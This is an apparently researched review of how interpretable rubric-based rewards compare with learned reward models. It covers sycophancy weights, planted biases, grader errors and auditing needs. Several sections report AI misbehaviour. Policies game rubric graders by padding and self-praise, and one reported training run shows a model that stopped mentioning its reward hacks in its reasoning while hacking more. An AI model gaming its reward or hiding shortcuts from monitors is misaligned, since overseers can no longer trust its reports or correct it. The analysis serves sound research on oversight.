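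A better way to test a feature's name would be to edit responses, as He and colleagues did to check their explanations. One could add a point about privacy to a response without changing its tone, and see whether the "ethical considerations" feature becomes more active. Then one could add only a polite ending to the original response and check the feature again. Such tests are also worth running because the autoencoder learned its features from the original language model, and Zhang and colleagues then retrained the layers that feed it, so a feature that began with one clear meaning may have lost it.

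In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) also build the reward from a sum of factors, but they don't allow a factor's activity or weight to be negative, so each factor can only add to the score. With ordinary weights, a score of 3 could be 1 + 2 or 50 − 47, and the second is much harder to interpret. The model also represents activities and weights as uncertain, with most assumed in advance to be close to zero, which discourages it from relying on many weak cues.

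Duan and colleagues report that this design makes the reward easier to interpret than strong alternatives do. It simplifies the sum, but it doesn't give the factors meanings. Training requires only that the total predict people's choices, so one factor could combine accuracy with length. A fault can lower the score only by making some factor less active, so a reader would see that something is missing but might not know what is wrong.

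ArmoRM takes the opposite approach, naming the objectives before training. Models of this type learn each objective from ratings of that quality, which may come from people or other AI models, so a "helpfulness" factor has at least learned to predict ratings of helpfulness. But the ratings are expensive to collect, and each factor is still an opaque score, so one can see that a response was rewarded for helpfulness but not what made it seem helpful.

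### Turning the tools on graders

A grader's verdict also comes from a network, so the same tools work on graders whose weights are public. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied seven kinds of cue, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found the response unhelpful. Notes like this made Llama 3.1 8B score responses an average of 1.56 points lower on a ten-point scale.

The researchers looked inside three open graders and derived a direction for each kind of cue from cases in which the cue had changed the score. For the three cues they tested this way, adding the direction while the grader read a clean response lowered the score, much as the cue would have. Subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score back close to normal. A random direction of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had less than half the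 effect of the right one but several times that of a random one, so the directions are only partly specific to their cues.

Xu and colleagues say the direction is sufficient to change the score, but they note that they haven't shown the cue normally works through it. They could tell almost perfectly from a grader's internal numbers whether a negative cue was present, with an AUC of about 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predicting whether the score would drop was harder, with an AUC of 0.82 on three unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. Some cues can evidently be detected inside a grader without changing its score, so finding a cue there doesn't prove that it affected the verdict.

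Mukherjee and Sitaram similarly distinguish three claims: that information can be read from a grader's internal numbers, that changing those numbers can change the verdict, and that the grader used the information to reach its verdict. They provide evidence for the first two but not the third. On a benchmark where the better-looking answer is the worse one, 50 open graders agreed with people only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the graders' internal numbers and on human labels agreed with people 84.6% of the time.

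Much of this gain came from surface features, since picking the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on that benchmark. But when the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifier still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels. The graders therefore contained some information about which answer was better that their verdicts didn't reflect. An auditor who found this information might wrongly conclude that the verdicts were based on it.

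The study also located some biases inside the graders. Turning off a few attention heads, which are parts of attention blocks, reduced the preference for answers in a certain position by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing a direction for length more than eliminated the length bias without changing the graders' agreement with people.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that graders evaluate responses through a small set of connections in the middle and later layers, shared across tasks, and then use separate routes to turn the result into an output such as a rating or a category. When a grader is inconsistent between answer formats, the inconsistency comes mostly from these routes, while the underlying evaluation stays stable. This might help explain why graders change their scores when someone renumbers the scale,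 and how Claude Haiku 4.5 could write that a response should fail and then record a pass, though nobody has traced either error this way.

Reading the internal numbers did not help when graders scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this on two sets of answers in Indian languages, with 50 and 44 graders, and the classifier tracked human scores no better than the graders' own scores did. They had predicted this, because with only one answer there is no second answer whose length or position could distort the verdict. But each set had just 80 human scores, which may have been too few for the classifier to find a modest signal.

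## Does a readable reward help people find faults?

Gaebler and colleagues built three rewards from Anthropic's constitution and, by reading the weights, found that one rewarded sycophancy, which the constitution discourages. They could see this because one of the criteria named sycophancy. Using criteria can also help keep faults out of a reward. When the researchers planted a gender bias in preference data, rewards built from criteria largely failed to learn it because no criterion expressed it.

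### A positive weight on sycophancy

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the constitution into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scale and the passage it came from. Many criteria describe situations that rarely arose in the experiments, so the researchers used only 89. They kept those whose scores varied enough to be informative, along with any they planned to adjust.

They didn't choose the starting weights by hand. They worked with three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored several responses to each of 800 prompts on the 89 criteria. It then read the whole constitution and ranked the responses by how well they followed it. The researchers fitted the weights that best explained these rankings. If r_i is the weighted sum of response *i*'s scores, the probability that the model picks *i* as the best of a set is

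$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

This extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two responses. After each pick, that response drops out and the formula applies to the rest.

Sycophancy needed a special grading procedure. The first version of the criterion looked for signs such as praise, but praise is sometimes deserved, as with a good poem. In the final version, the grader rewrites the prompt to remove any hint of what the user hopes to hear, gets a fresh reply to it, and compares that reply with the original response. If the original leans towards the user's wishes, it gets a sycophancy score from 1, for a change of emphasis, to 4, for a completely different assessment. If it leans the other way, the score goes to a separate criterion called "performative independence". This counterfactual test gives more reason to trust that the criterion measures sycophancy than a grader's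 reading of the response alone would.

The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma had the constitution in its prompt when it ranked the responses, so someone who read only its instructions would have expected a negative weight. The rubrics that OpenAI's ARGO extracted also suggested mild sycophancy, but they only approximate a reward model. Gemma's positive weight is certainly part of the reward, because the reward here is the weighted sum itself.

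The researchers then changed the reward to

$$r' = r_0 - \beta\,\sigma\,(g_{\text{syc}} + g_{\text{ind}})$$

where r₀ is the original reward, g_syc and g_ind are the scores for sycophancy and performative independence, σ is the standard deviation of r₀ across the feedback responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 1, each point of sycophancy costs a response one standard deviation. For each of 1,000 requests for feedback, the researchers selected the candidate response with the highest reward, then fine-tuned the model on the selected responses.

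To measure the effect, they had the fine-tuned models rate the same text from 1 to 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings for all three models. The training texts were poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also narrowed for arguments. The gap didn't close completely, partly because the grading was noisy. Even with an unlimited penalty, the more sycophantic of two responses gets the higher reward if the grader happens to give it the lower sycophancy score.

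Developers can also penalise sycophancy in an opaque reward model. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* uses a simple classifier to detect signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal numbers. Subtracting a penalty based on this classifier made several open models less sycophantic. However, Fein and colleagues had trouble removing sycophancy from reward models without side effects. Someone also has to suspect sycophancy before building such a classifier, whereas people reading a list of 89 weights could notice a problem they hadn't thought of. Gaebler and colleagues had already chosen to study sycophancy, so their experiment doesn't test that advantage.

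### What the sign of a weight means

A weight shows how much a criterion adds to the reward when all the other scores stay the same. Its sign can therefore depend on which other criteria are in the rubric. Suppose a model rates four pieces of feedback, and its rating is always twice the encouragement score minus the sycophancy score (the numbers are invented):

| Response | Sycophancy | Encouragement | Model's rating |
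|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the rubric includes both criteria, the fitted weights are +2 for encouragement and −1 for sycophancy. If it leaves out encouragement, the fit can only compare the sycophantic responses, which have an average rating of 2, with the others, which have an average rating of 1. The weight on sycophancy becomes +1, although the responses and ratings haven't changed. This example fits ratings by least squares, but the sign also flips if one fits the formula above to the ranking of these four responses.

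The positive weight for Gemma may therefore mean that Gemma rewarded responses for giving in to the user, or that the sycophantic responses had some other quality that Gemma rewarded and that the other 88 criteria missed or measured badly. A general preference for generous ratings is unlikely to explain the weight, because each text appeared once with a user who liked it and once with a user who disliked it. A generous rating would count as sycophantic in the first case and independent in the second, so the effects of such a preference should largely cancel out.

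The scoring of harmful requests could also have raised the sycophancy weight, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. The 800 prompts included harmful requests, for which some candidate responses came from an existing dataset. The researchers gave these responses a sycophancy score of zero without running the comparison. If a milder rewrite received a positive sycophancy score, and Gemma ranked it above the originals because it was less harmful, the sycophancy weight would rise unless the harm criteria fully accounted for the difference. Gaebler and colleagues have released their scores and rankings, so anyone can refit the weights without the harmful requests and see whether the sycophancy weight changes sign.

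The positive weight is worth correcting whatever its cause, because it gives the higher reward to the more sycophantic of two otherwise equal responses.

A reward can give sycophancy a negative weight and still favor a sycophantic response. In the table, response 4 is sycophantic but scores highest with weights of +2 on encouragement and −1 on sycophancy, because it is also the most encouraging. Response 2 scores highest only if the weight on sycophancy falls below −2. Something similar may have happened with GPT-OSS, since a stronger penalty made it less sycophantic even though the weight on sycophancy was already negative. Someone who checked only the signs of the weights would have seen no problem.

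Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which criteria for bad behavior can't have positive weights and criteria for good behavior can't have negative ones. It gave similar results, and readers don't have to check for wrong signs. In the example without encouragement, this rule would set the sycophancy weight to 0 instead of +1. In a larger rubric, though, the fit could put more weight on a criterion for good behavior that sycophantic responses often meet, and the sign of that weight would look correct to a reader.

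### A bias that the criteria can't express

In the gender experiment, a model read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs, one in which women held at least 90% of the positions and one in which they held at most 10%. Each description appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The researchers started with the model's own preferences between the two recommendations and, with probability *q*, reversed each one that went against the stereotype. At *q* = 1, every preference matched the stereotype.

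As *q* rose, policies trained with black-box reward models made more stereotyped recommendations. They did this even when choosing films for a friend, a task where the researchers had planted no bias. Policies trained with rubric-based rewards changed little in either task.

Suppose the jobs are preschool teacher and electrician, and the biased data favour teaching for Ashley and electrical work for Michael. A black-box reward model can learn this pattern because its input includes both the name and the job. The rubric has a criterion for treating people differently because of their demographic group, but it measures only how far a response departs from the one given without demographic details, not which group benefits. A weight on this criterion can therefore discourage treating Ashley and Michael differently, but it can't favour the stereotyped pattern over its opposite. Some bias could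 still get in through other criteria, for example if the grader rated stereotyped recommendations as more considerate.

However, the two kinds of reward model learned from different data. The researchers tuned the black-box models on 400 pairs of job recommendations, all subject to the planted bias. They fitted the rubric's weights to 200 of those pairs plus unbiased rankings for 600 other prompts. Ranking *n* responses takes *n* − 1 choices, so the job pairs supplied only about 200 of roughly 3,200 choices. Some of the rubric's stability may come from the unbiased data. Fitting both kinds of model to the same pairs would show how much.

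Both experiments also have limits as tests of training. The researchers selected responses from fixed sets of candidates and fine-tuned on them. They did not use on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps writing new responses and learning from their rewards, so the policy had no chance to discover responses that exploit the grader or gaps in the rubric. The model being trained also did all the scoring and ranking, and each setting had only one training run.

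A study of university admissions offers a more even comparison. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, used 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions staff had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers added an average of *b* points to men's scores, subtracted an average of *b* from women's, and trained models to predict the altered scores. Some models used text embeddings, which represent a document as a list of numbers with no individual meanings. Others used 396 readable measures, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendation letters. Neither set of inputs listed the applicant's gender.

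To measure bias, the researchers rewrote each application with male and female names, pronouns and similar details, then compared the predicted scores. If a model learns the altered scores perfectly, its average gap in favour of men is

$$\text{gap} = \text{gap}_0 + 2b\,D$$

where gap₀ is the gap for a model trained on the original scores, and D is how much the rewriting changes the probability, judging from the model's inputs, that the applicant is a man. For the embeddings, gap₀ was −0.67 and D was 0.912, so they revealed gender almost completely. With *b* = 2.5, the predicted gap is −0.67 + 5 × 0.912, or 3.89 points. Most applicants scored between 10 and 17, so this is a large advantage, and women nearly disappeared from the top 20%. With the readable measures, the gap was virtually zero at every level of planted bias, because changing a name doesn't change a grade in calculus.

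Even after names and pronouns were removed from the text, a classifier could still use the embeddings to tell men from women quite well, with an AUC of 0.81. Giving a model both the embeddings and the readable measures improved its predictions of the biased scores but worsened its predictions of the original scores. Systems such as OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, which add an opaque score to a readable sum, face a similar risk because the opaque score can introduce a bias that the rules cannot represent.

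Bias can enter even when the criteria are readable. Isley and colleagues point out that if women do more public service, scores biased against women will lower the fitted weight on public service. Someone reading the weights would see only that public service counts for little, and could easily mistake this for a policy choice. In their data, the share of women among the top applicants stayed stable, so any such distortion was probably small.

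A model can be biased even if its training scores aren't. The embedding model favoured women, with a gap of −0.67, although nobody had altered the scores. This bias almost vanished when the researchers added the readable measures, so they suspect that the model had been using gender as a proxy for missing information. They suggest that the same could be true of a well-known hiring algorithm at Amazon, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's". It may have lacked information about job-relevant qualities that correlate with gender, although people usually blame biased hiring decisions in the past. A strange weight can therefore reveal a problem without showing whether to correct the training data or add a criterion.

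### Do people find more faults?

No published experiment appears to have planted faults in a reward and tested whether people find more of them with readable criteria than with only a score. Gaebler and colleagues show that a readable weight can reveal a fault, but nobody tried to find the same fault without the weights.

*Evalet* (2025) comes closest to answering this question. It presents a tool in which a grader picks out passages of a text that bear on a criterion and judges each one separately. Ten people who had worked with language models used it to review a grader's verdicts on horror stories and advertisements. They saw separate verdicts on passages for one kind of text, and a single overall score and explanation for the other. In 15 minutes, they listed an average of 3.4 problems with the grader when they saw separate verdicts and 2.3 when they saw overall ones. Participants said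 that the shorter passages were easier to check, and that they could compare similar passages to see whether the grader was consistent.

Separate verdicts didn't help participants find more faults in the stories and advertisements themselves. They listed 2.7 faults with separate verdicts and 3.6 with overall ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had no list of known faults to check their answers against, so a "problem" they reported with the grader could be a disagreement about taste. Because both versions included written explanations, the study doesn't show how people would do with only a score.

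Showing people a model's weights can even make them worse at catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of features, like a rubric-based reward. Everyone who had its help saw the same predictions, but only some saw the weights. When the model used just two features, seeing the weights made people better at predicting its output.

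The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In most of the experiments, people who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail distracted them from the odd layout. When people saw a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights also did better in an experiment where they estimated every price before seeing the model.

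These participants were members of the public estimating prices, and a trained auditor with more time might do better. But the model had at most eight features, while Gaebler and colleagues' reward has 89. The results suggest that auditors should judge a response themselves before they look at its scores.

It also matters whether people know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes models deliberately trained to rely on misleading signals. Explanations produced after training could reveal this reliance if people already knew about the signal, but not reliably otherwise. Those explanations are less direct than a reward's weights, so readable rewards may do better. Other user studies measure how well people understand an agent, not whether they find faults. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual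 Action Outcomes* (2023), for example, participants saw information about an agent's reward and had to predict which parts of the reward the agent prioritized.

### Faults in rewards that anyone could read

Researchers working on self-driving cars have long written rewards by hand, as sums of terms such as progress and collisions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined ten published examples in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Seven of the nine for which they could make the comparison gave a higher total reward to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that never leaves its parking space.

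Such a reward is easy to write by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each percent of the route it completes and loses 10 points for crashing. Each term has the right sign and seems reasonable by itself, but crashing halfway earns 50 − 10 = 40 points, while staying parked earns 0.

The other two rewards failed a stricter test, which asks how often a car could crash before driving became no better than staying parked. Suppose a successful ten-kilometre trip earns 100 points, a crash halfway costs 100 and staying parked earns 0. Driving then breaks even when half of all trips end in a crash, or one crash for every 15 kilometres driven. By this measure, even the most cautious of the nine rewards would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

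Faults remained in these rewards even though their designers could read every term. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably, which doesn't require comparing a crash with staying parked. Knox and colleagues found the faults by scoring outcomes whose correct ranking was obvious. This test needs only the scores, so it works equally well on an opaque reward model. A readable reward has the advantage that a developer can then see that the collision penalty is too small and increase it.

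## Can readable criteria give auditors false assurance?

A careful reader could have found the faults in the self-driving rewards, because they were in the formulas. But a rubric can mislead an auditor even when all its criteria make sense. The grader may credit responses for criteria they don't meet, and the rubric may omit something important. Both problems tend to get worse during training, as the policy learns to exploit them.

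### Credit for criteria that responses don't meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured wrongly given credit by having different graders apply the same criteria to the same responses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted rubric. In each subject, one policy was trained on rewards from a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another on rewards from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the responses, but its verdicts did not affect the reward.

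Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and calculated how many of them the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{wrong share} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training grader marks the criterion as met now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and J is 1 if all three panel members mark it as not met. Suppose a response gains credit for criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel marks the first as not met. The wrong share is then 5/10, or 50%.

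| Training grader | Subject | Wrong share of new credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the panel rejected about two thirds of the apparent progress in the grader's verdicts. The weak grader's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same increase in wrong credit.

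Part of that increase may be noise, because a grader sometimes changes its verdict on a criterion even though the response is no better. Once the policy stops improving, such changes make up more of the new credit, whether or not the policy is exploiting the grader. But noise alone wouldn't keep pushing up the grader's average score. The medical policy trained with the weak grader also declined on an outside test of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, from 0.293 at step 200 to 0.277 at step 450. The one trained with the stronger grader finished at 0.316.

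The panel can be wrong too. On answers that medical and science experts had labelled, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a 100-point measure of agreement (macro-F1, which gives equal weight to passes and fails). GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did. When it disagrees with the panel, there is little reason to assume the panel is right, so the 15% to 28% in the table isn't GPT-OSS-120B's error rate. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger, since it scored only 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

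The researchers collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 described in one sentence why the grader had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The table illustrates the results with an invented criterion, "tells the user to stop the drug and see a doctor today, because it can damage the liver".

| Mistake | Share | A response that wrongly earns credit |
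|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says to see a doctor today but not to stop the drug |
| Treating implicit content as explicit | 34.6% | Gives both pieces of advice but never mentions the liver |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Discusses the drug's side effects in general |

The grading instructions told graders to mark a criterion as met only if the response satisfied every part of it. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. These mistakes are easy to miss in a table of verdicts, because a reader who sees "met" beside a criterion with two requirements will naturally assume that the response satisfied both.

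### When the two graders' scores move apart

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on questions from outside the training data. GPT-4o-mini was again the training grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the stronger one. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on medical rubrics and tested on difficult HealthBench conversations. The score Sonnet gave it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the score from Sonnet fell 21.5 points from its peak.

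A constant difference in strictness could explain a gap between the two graders' scores, but not why one score fell while the other rose. Sonnet might have become harsher as the style of the responses changed, so it helps that the researchers also examined the responses. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science response ran to the length limit. At the same time, GPT-4o-mini was awarding the policy 98% of the available reward on medical prompts like those used in training, so an auditor who saw only those verdicts would have thought the policy nearly perfect.

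Yang and colleagues suspect that fixed rubrics encourage this. Many criteria are generic, such as "well-organized", so a policy that opens every answer with a tidy list of bullet points can earn the same credit at every step. Their remedy is to ignore a random subset of each rubric's criteria at each training step, while scoring all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria. These are Sonnet's average scores over steps 400 to 600:

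| Criteria ignored at each step | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Peak scores hardly changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science. The main benefit was a slower decline afterwards. In science, ignoring half the criteria reduced the fall from 21.5 points to 16.4. Each setting had only one training run, and the gains in medicine are small enough to be due to chance.

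This remedy also complicates the record, because a response's reward depends on which criteria counted at that step. The researchers base the random choice of criteria on the prompt's identifier and the step number, so someone with both could reconstruct the choice.

### What the rubric leaves out

A better grader can't make up for a missing criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with the medical policy trained with the stronger grader. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but they preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged the same responses without them.

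When they judged without a rubric, the panel members rated several qualities from 1 to 7. The trained model improved on only one of these:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics may explain this. The researchers sorted about 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew to 2.8 times their original length, and the number of incorrect claims increased.

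Criteria probably often give more weight to including facts than to avoiding misleading statements, because people can list the facts a good answer should contain but not all the ways an answer could mislead. Even in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, 76.1% of the weight rewards inclusion.

It is less certain that the trained model was worse overall. When the panel judged without a rubric, it was instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. This instruction is sensible for medical advice, but it disadvantages a policy that has learned to write long lists. The comparison also relied only on language models, and the trained model had improved on HealthBench, although HealthBench's criteria also mostly reward answers for what they include.

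Better grading reduced the harm. In a comparison of all four policies, those trained with the weak grader lost 2.26 points of overall quality in medicine and 1.65 in science, while those trained with the stronger grader lost 0.95 and 0.31. The remaining loss is harder to find in the records, because an auditor could confirm that every verdict was right and still miss the padding if no criterion mentioned it.

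### Biases planted in a grader

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a grader's biases or when the policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases of their own so that they would know both. They computed the reward as

$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where r_clean is the ordinary score from a grader with a rubric, and *b* is 1 if the response has a planted feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. Someone who read only the rubrics would have had no reason to suspect that any of them earned a bonus.

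The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with each feature on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. Self-praise did the most damage on health questions. The resulting model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without a planted bias and 42.8 for the original model.

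Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, and it began sooner when the feature was already fairly common in good responses. For health questions, blessings were about as common in good responses as in poor ones, and exploitation began at step 68. The odds of self-praise were only 0.57 times as high in good responses, and exploitation began at step 460. An auditor who found nothing wrong in the first 400 steps of that run would have been right about those steps but would have learned little about the finished model.

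Wang and colleagues then tested whether language models could detect the exploitation from the training logs. The detectors were given the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The best detector, an agent that compared early responses with late ones and ran its own calculations, found the exploitation in all six runs. Its estimates of when the exploitation began missed the researchers' reference ranges by only 11 steps in total. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Giving one of them the scores didn't help.

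The simpler monitors worked much like an auditor reading one record at a time. A single self-praising response may just seem clumsy, and the problem becomes clear only when such responses grow more common. Real biases may be harder to detect because they are usually less clear-cut than a bonus that is either on or off. The policy had exploited the grader in all six test runs, so the results don't show how often the detectors would raise a false alarm.

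### Stable verdicts that aren't valid

Running Gemma-4-31B again didn't reveal its preference for particular numbers on a rating scale. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, looked for other graders that are consistent but biased in a study of 21 graders from nine companies, which made about 541,000 judgments. Each grader chose the better of two responses. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and measured position bias as

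$$\text{bias} = \left|P(\text{first position wins}) - 0.5\right|$$

Each response appears first once, so a fair grader should choose the first position about half the time. A grader that always chose the first position would be perfectly self-consistent but have the highest possible bias, 0.5.

Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement between repeated runs, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But its position bias was 0.192, meaning it chose one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an agreement of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Of the 16 graders tested for both properties, only these two had agreement above 0.95 and bias above 0.10. Other graders, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004, had almost no position bias.

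The study covered comparisons between responses, with built-in reasoning turned off in the models that had it. A rubric grader that sees one response at a time can't favour a response for its position, but it can be consistent for other bad reasons, as Gemma was.

A high rate of agreement with people can also mislead an auditor. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of expert preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.51. The correction can explain only part of this gap, though Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to it. They put the rate expected by chance at about one third, and 85% agreement would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.78. The rest of the gap probably arises because the percentage leaves out comparisons that the experts called ties, while kappa appears to include them. Anyone who relies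 on a figure like 85% therefore needs to know which comparisons it covers.

### A sound rule applied to the wrong text

A rule can also do harm when the training system applies it to the wrong text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how this happened at Google. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning that a model wrote before its answer. The model could then avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts, even if it still took them.

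Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with it became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

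These figures allow a rough estimate of what happened to the hacks themselves. Suppose the number of hacks grew by 26%, in line with the features associated with them:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this assumption, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Someone monitoring the model by searching for words about hacking would have seen a 61% drop and concluded that the problem was going away.

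In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the misplaced penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the earlier run. An auditor would have found nothing wrong with a rule against shortcuts, because its wording doesn't show which text the penalty covers. The same accident could happen with a learned reward model, but when a written rule sounds sensible, it is easier to assume that it works as intended.

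### A reason beside every mistake

The graders used by Mahmoud and colleagues had to explain every verdict in writing, so an auditor who looked up one of the 53,447 wrong credits would have found a reason for it in the record. That reason may be true but incomplete. For example, "The response tells the user to see a doctor today" accurately describes a response that never says to stop the drug. The omission is easy to overlook because the explanation draws attention to what the response got right.

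Whether this leads people to accept more wrong verdicts is a separate question. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's weights were often worse at correcting its obvious mistake, which is a reason for concern. This is only indirect evidence about a grader's explanations, because participants saw weights rather than written reasons. A fair test would give auditors the same mixture of right and wrong verdicts, with and without the explanations, and count how many of each they accepted. If the explanations made auditors accept more of both, they would have raised trust without improving judgment.

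### What the records make possible

Supporters of rubrics can fairly reply that criterion-level records helped researchers see what went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues could classify the graders' mistakes because each was tied to a written criterion and came with an explanation. With only a score, they would have known just that the training grader and the panel disagreed about a response.

Yang and colleagues got similar help from their records. They compared verdicts on each criterion and found that GPT-4o-mini's errors were almost all too generous, since it rejected a criterion that Sonnet accepted at most 3.1% of the time. They then sorted the criteria by type to see where ignoring some of them in training had helped. For the eight-billion-parameter policy, Sonnet marked 55.9% of the science criteria asking for a comparison as met when training ignored half the criteria, and 41.9% when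 training used them all. The difference was smaller for criteria asking for an example, at 63.4% against 59.5%. A researcher with only a learned reward model's scores would have to guess at such categories and test each guess, as in the search that found triple spaces.

However, most of these failures were first found without the criterion-level records. Yang and colleagues could see from total scores alone that the graders diverged, and they note that earlier researchers had found the same rise and fall in quality with learned reward models. The agents that detected the planted biases had the rubrics but no verdicts on individual criteria. The panel preferred the original medical model only when judging without the rubrics.

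The imbalance in the medical rubrics is an exception, because an auditor could have found it before training began by sorting the criteria into those that reward including something and those that penalise errors or padding, then adding up the weights. A learned reward model may have the same imbalance, but it has no list of criteria to sort.

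## What would an outside auditor need to check each kind of reward?

Most of the researchers who found these faults had built the reward or could run it as often as they liked. An outside auditor, such as a regulator or an independent evaluator, has only what the developer provides. The auditor mainly needs records to check a rule-based reward, and the model itself to check a learned reward model.

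### Records and access

| Question | Rule-based reward | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer mean to reward? | Every criterion, including earlier versions | The labelers' instructions and the preference data |
| What did a response get credit for? | The verdict on each criterion and the grader's full output | No record exists, so the auditor has to edit responses and score them again |
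| How did that become one number? | The weights and formula, plus any learned reward or penalty in the total | The network's own calculation, plus any later penalty or rescaling |
| What led to the verdict or score? | The grader itself, with its exact version, prompt and settings | The reward model's weights, its base model and the details of its training |
| Which text did the system score? | The exact text the grader received | The exact text the reward model received |

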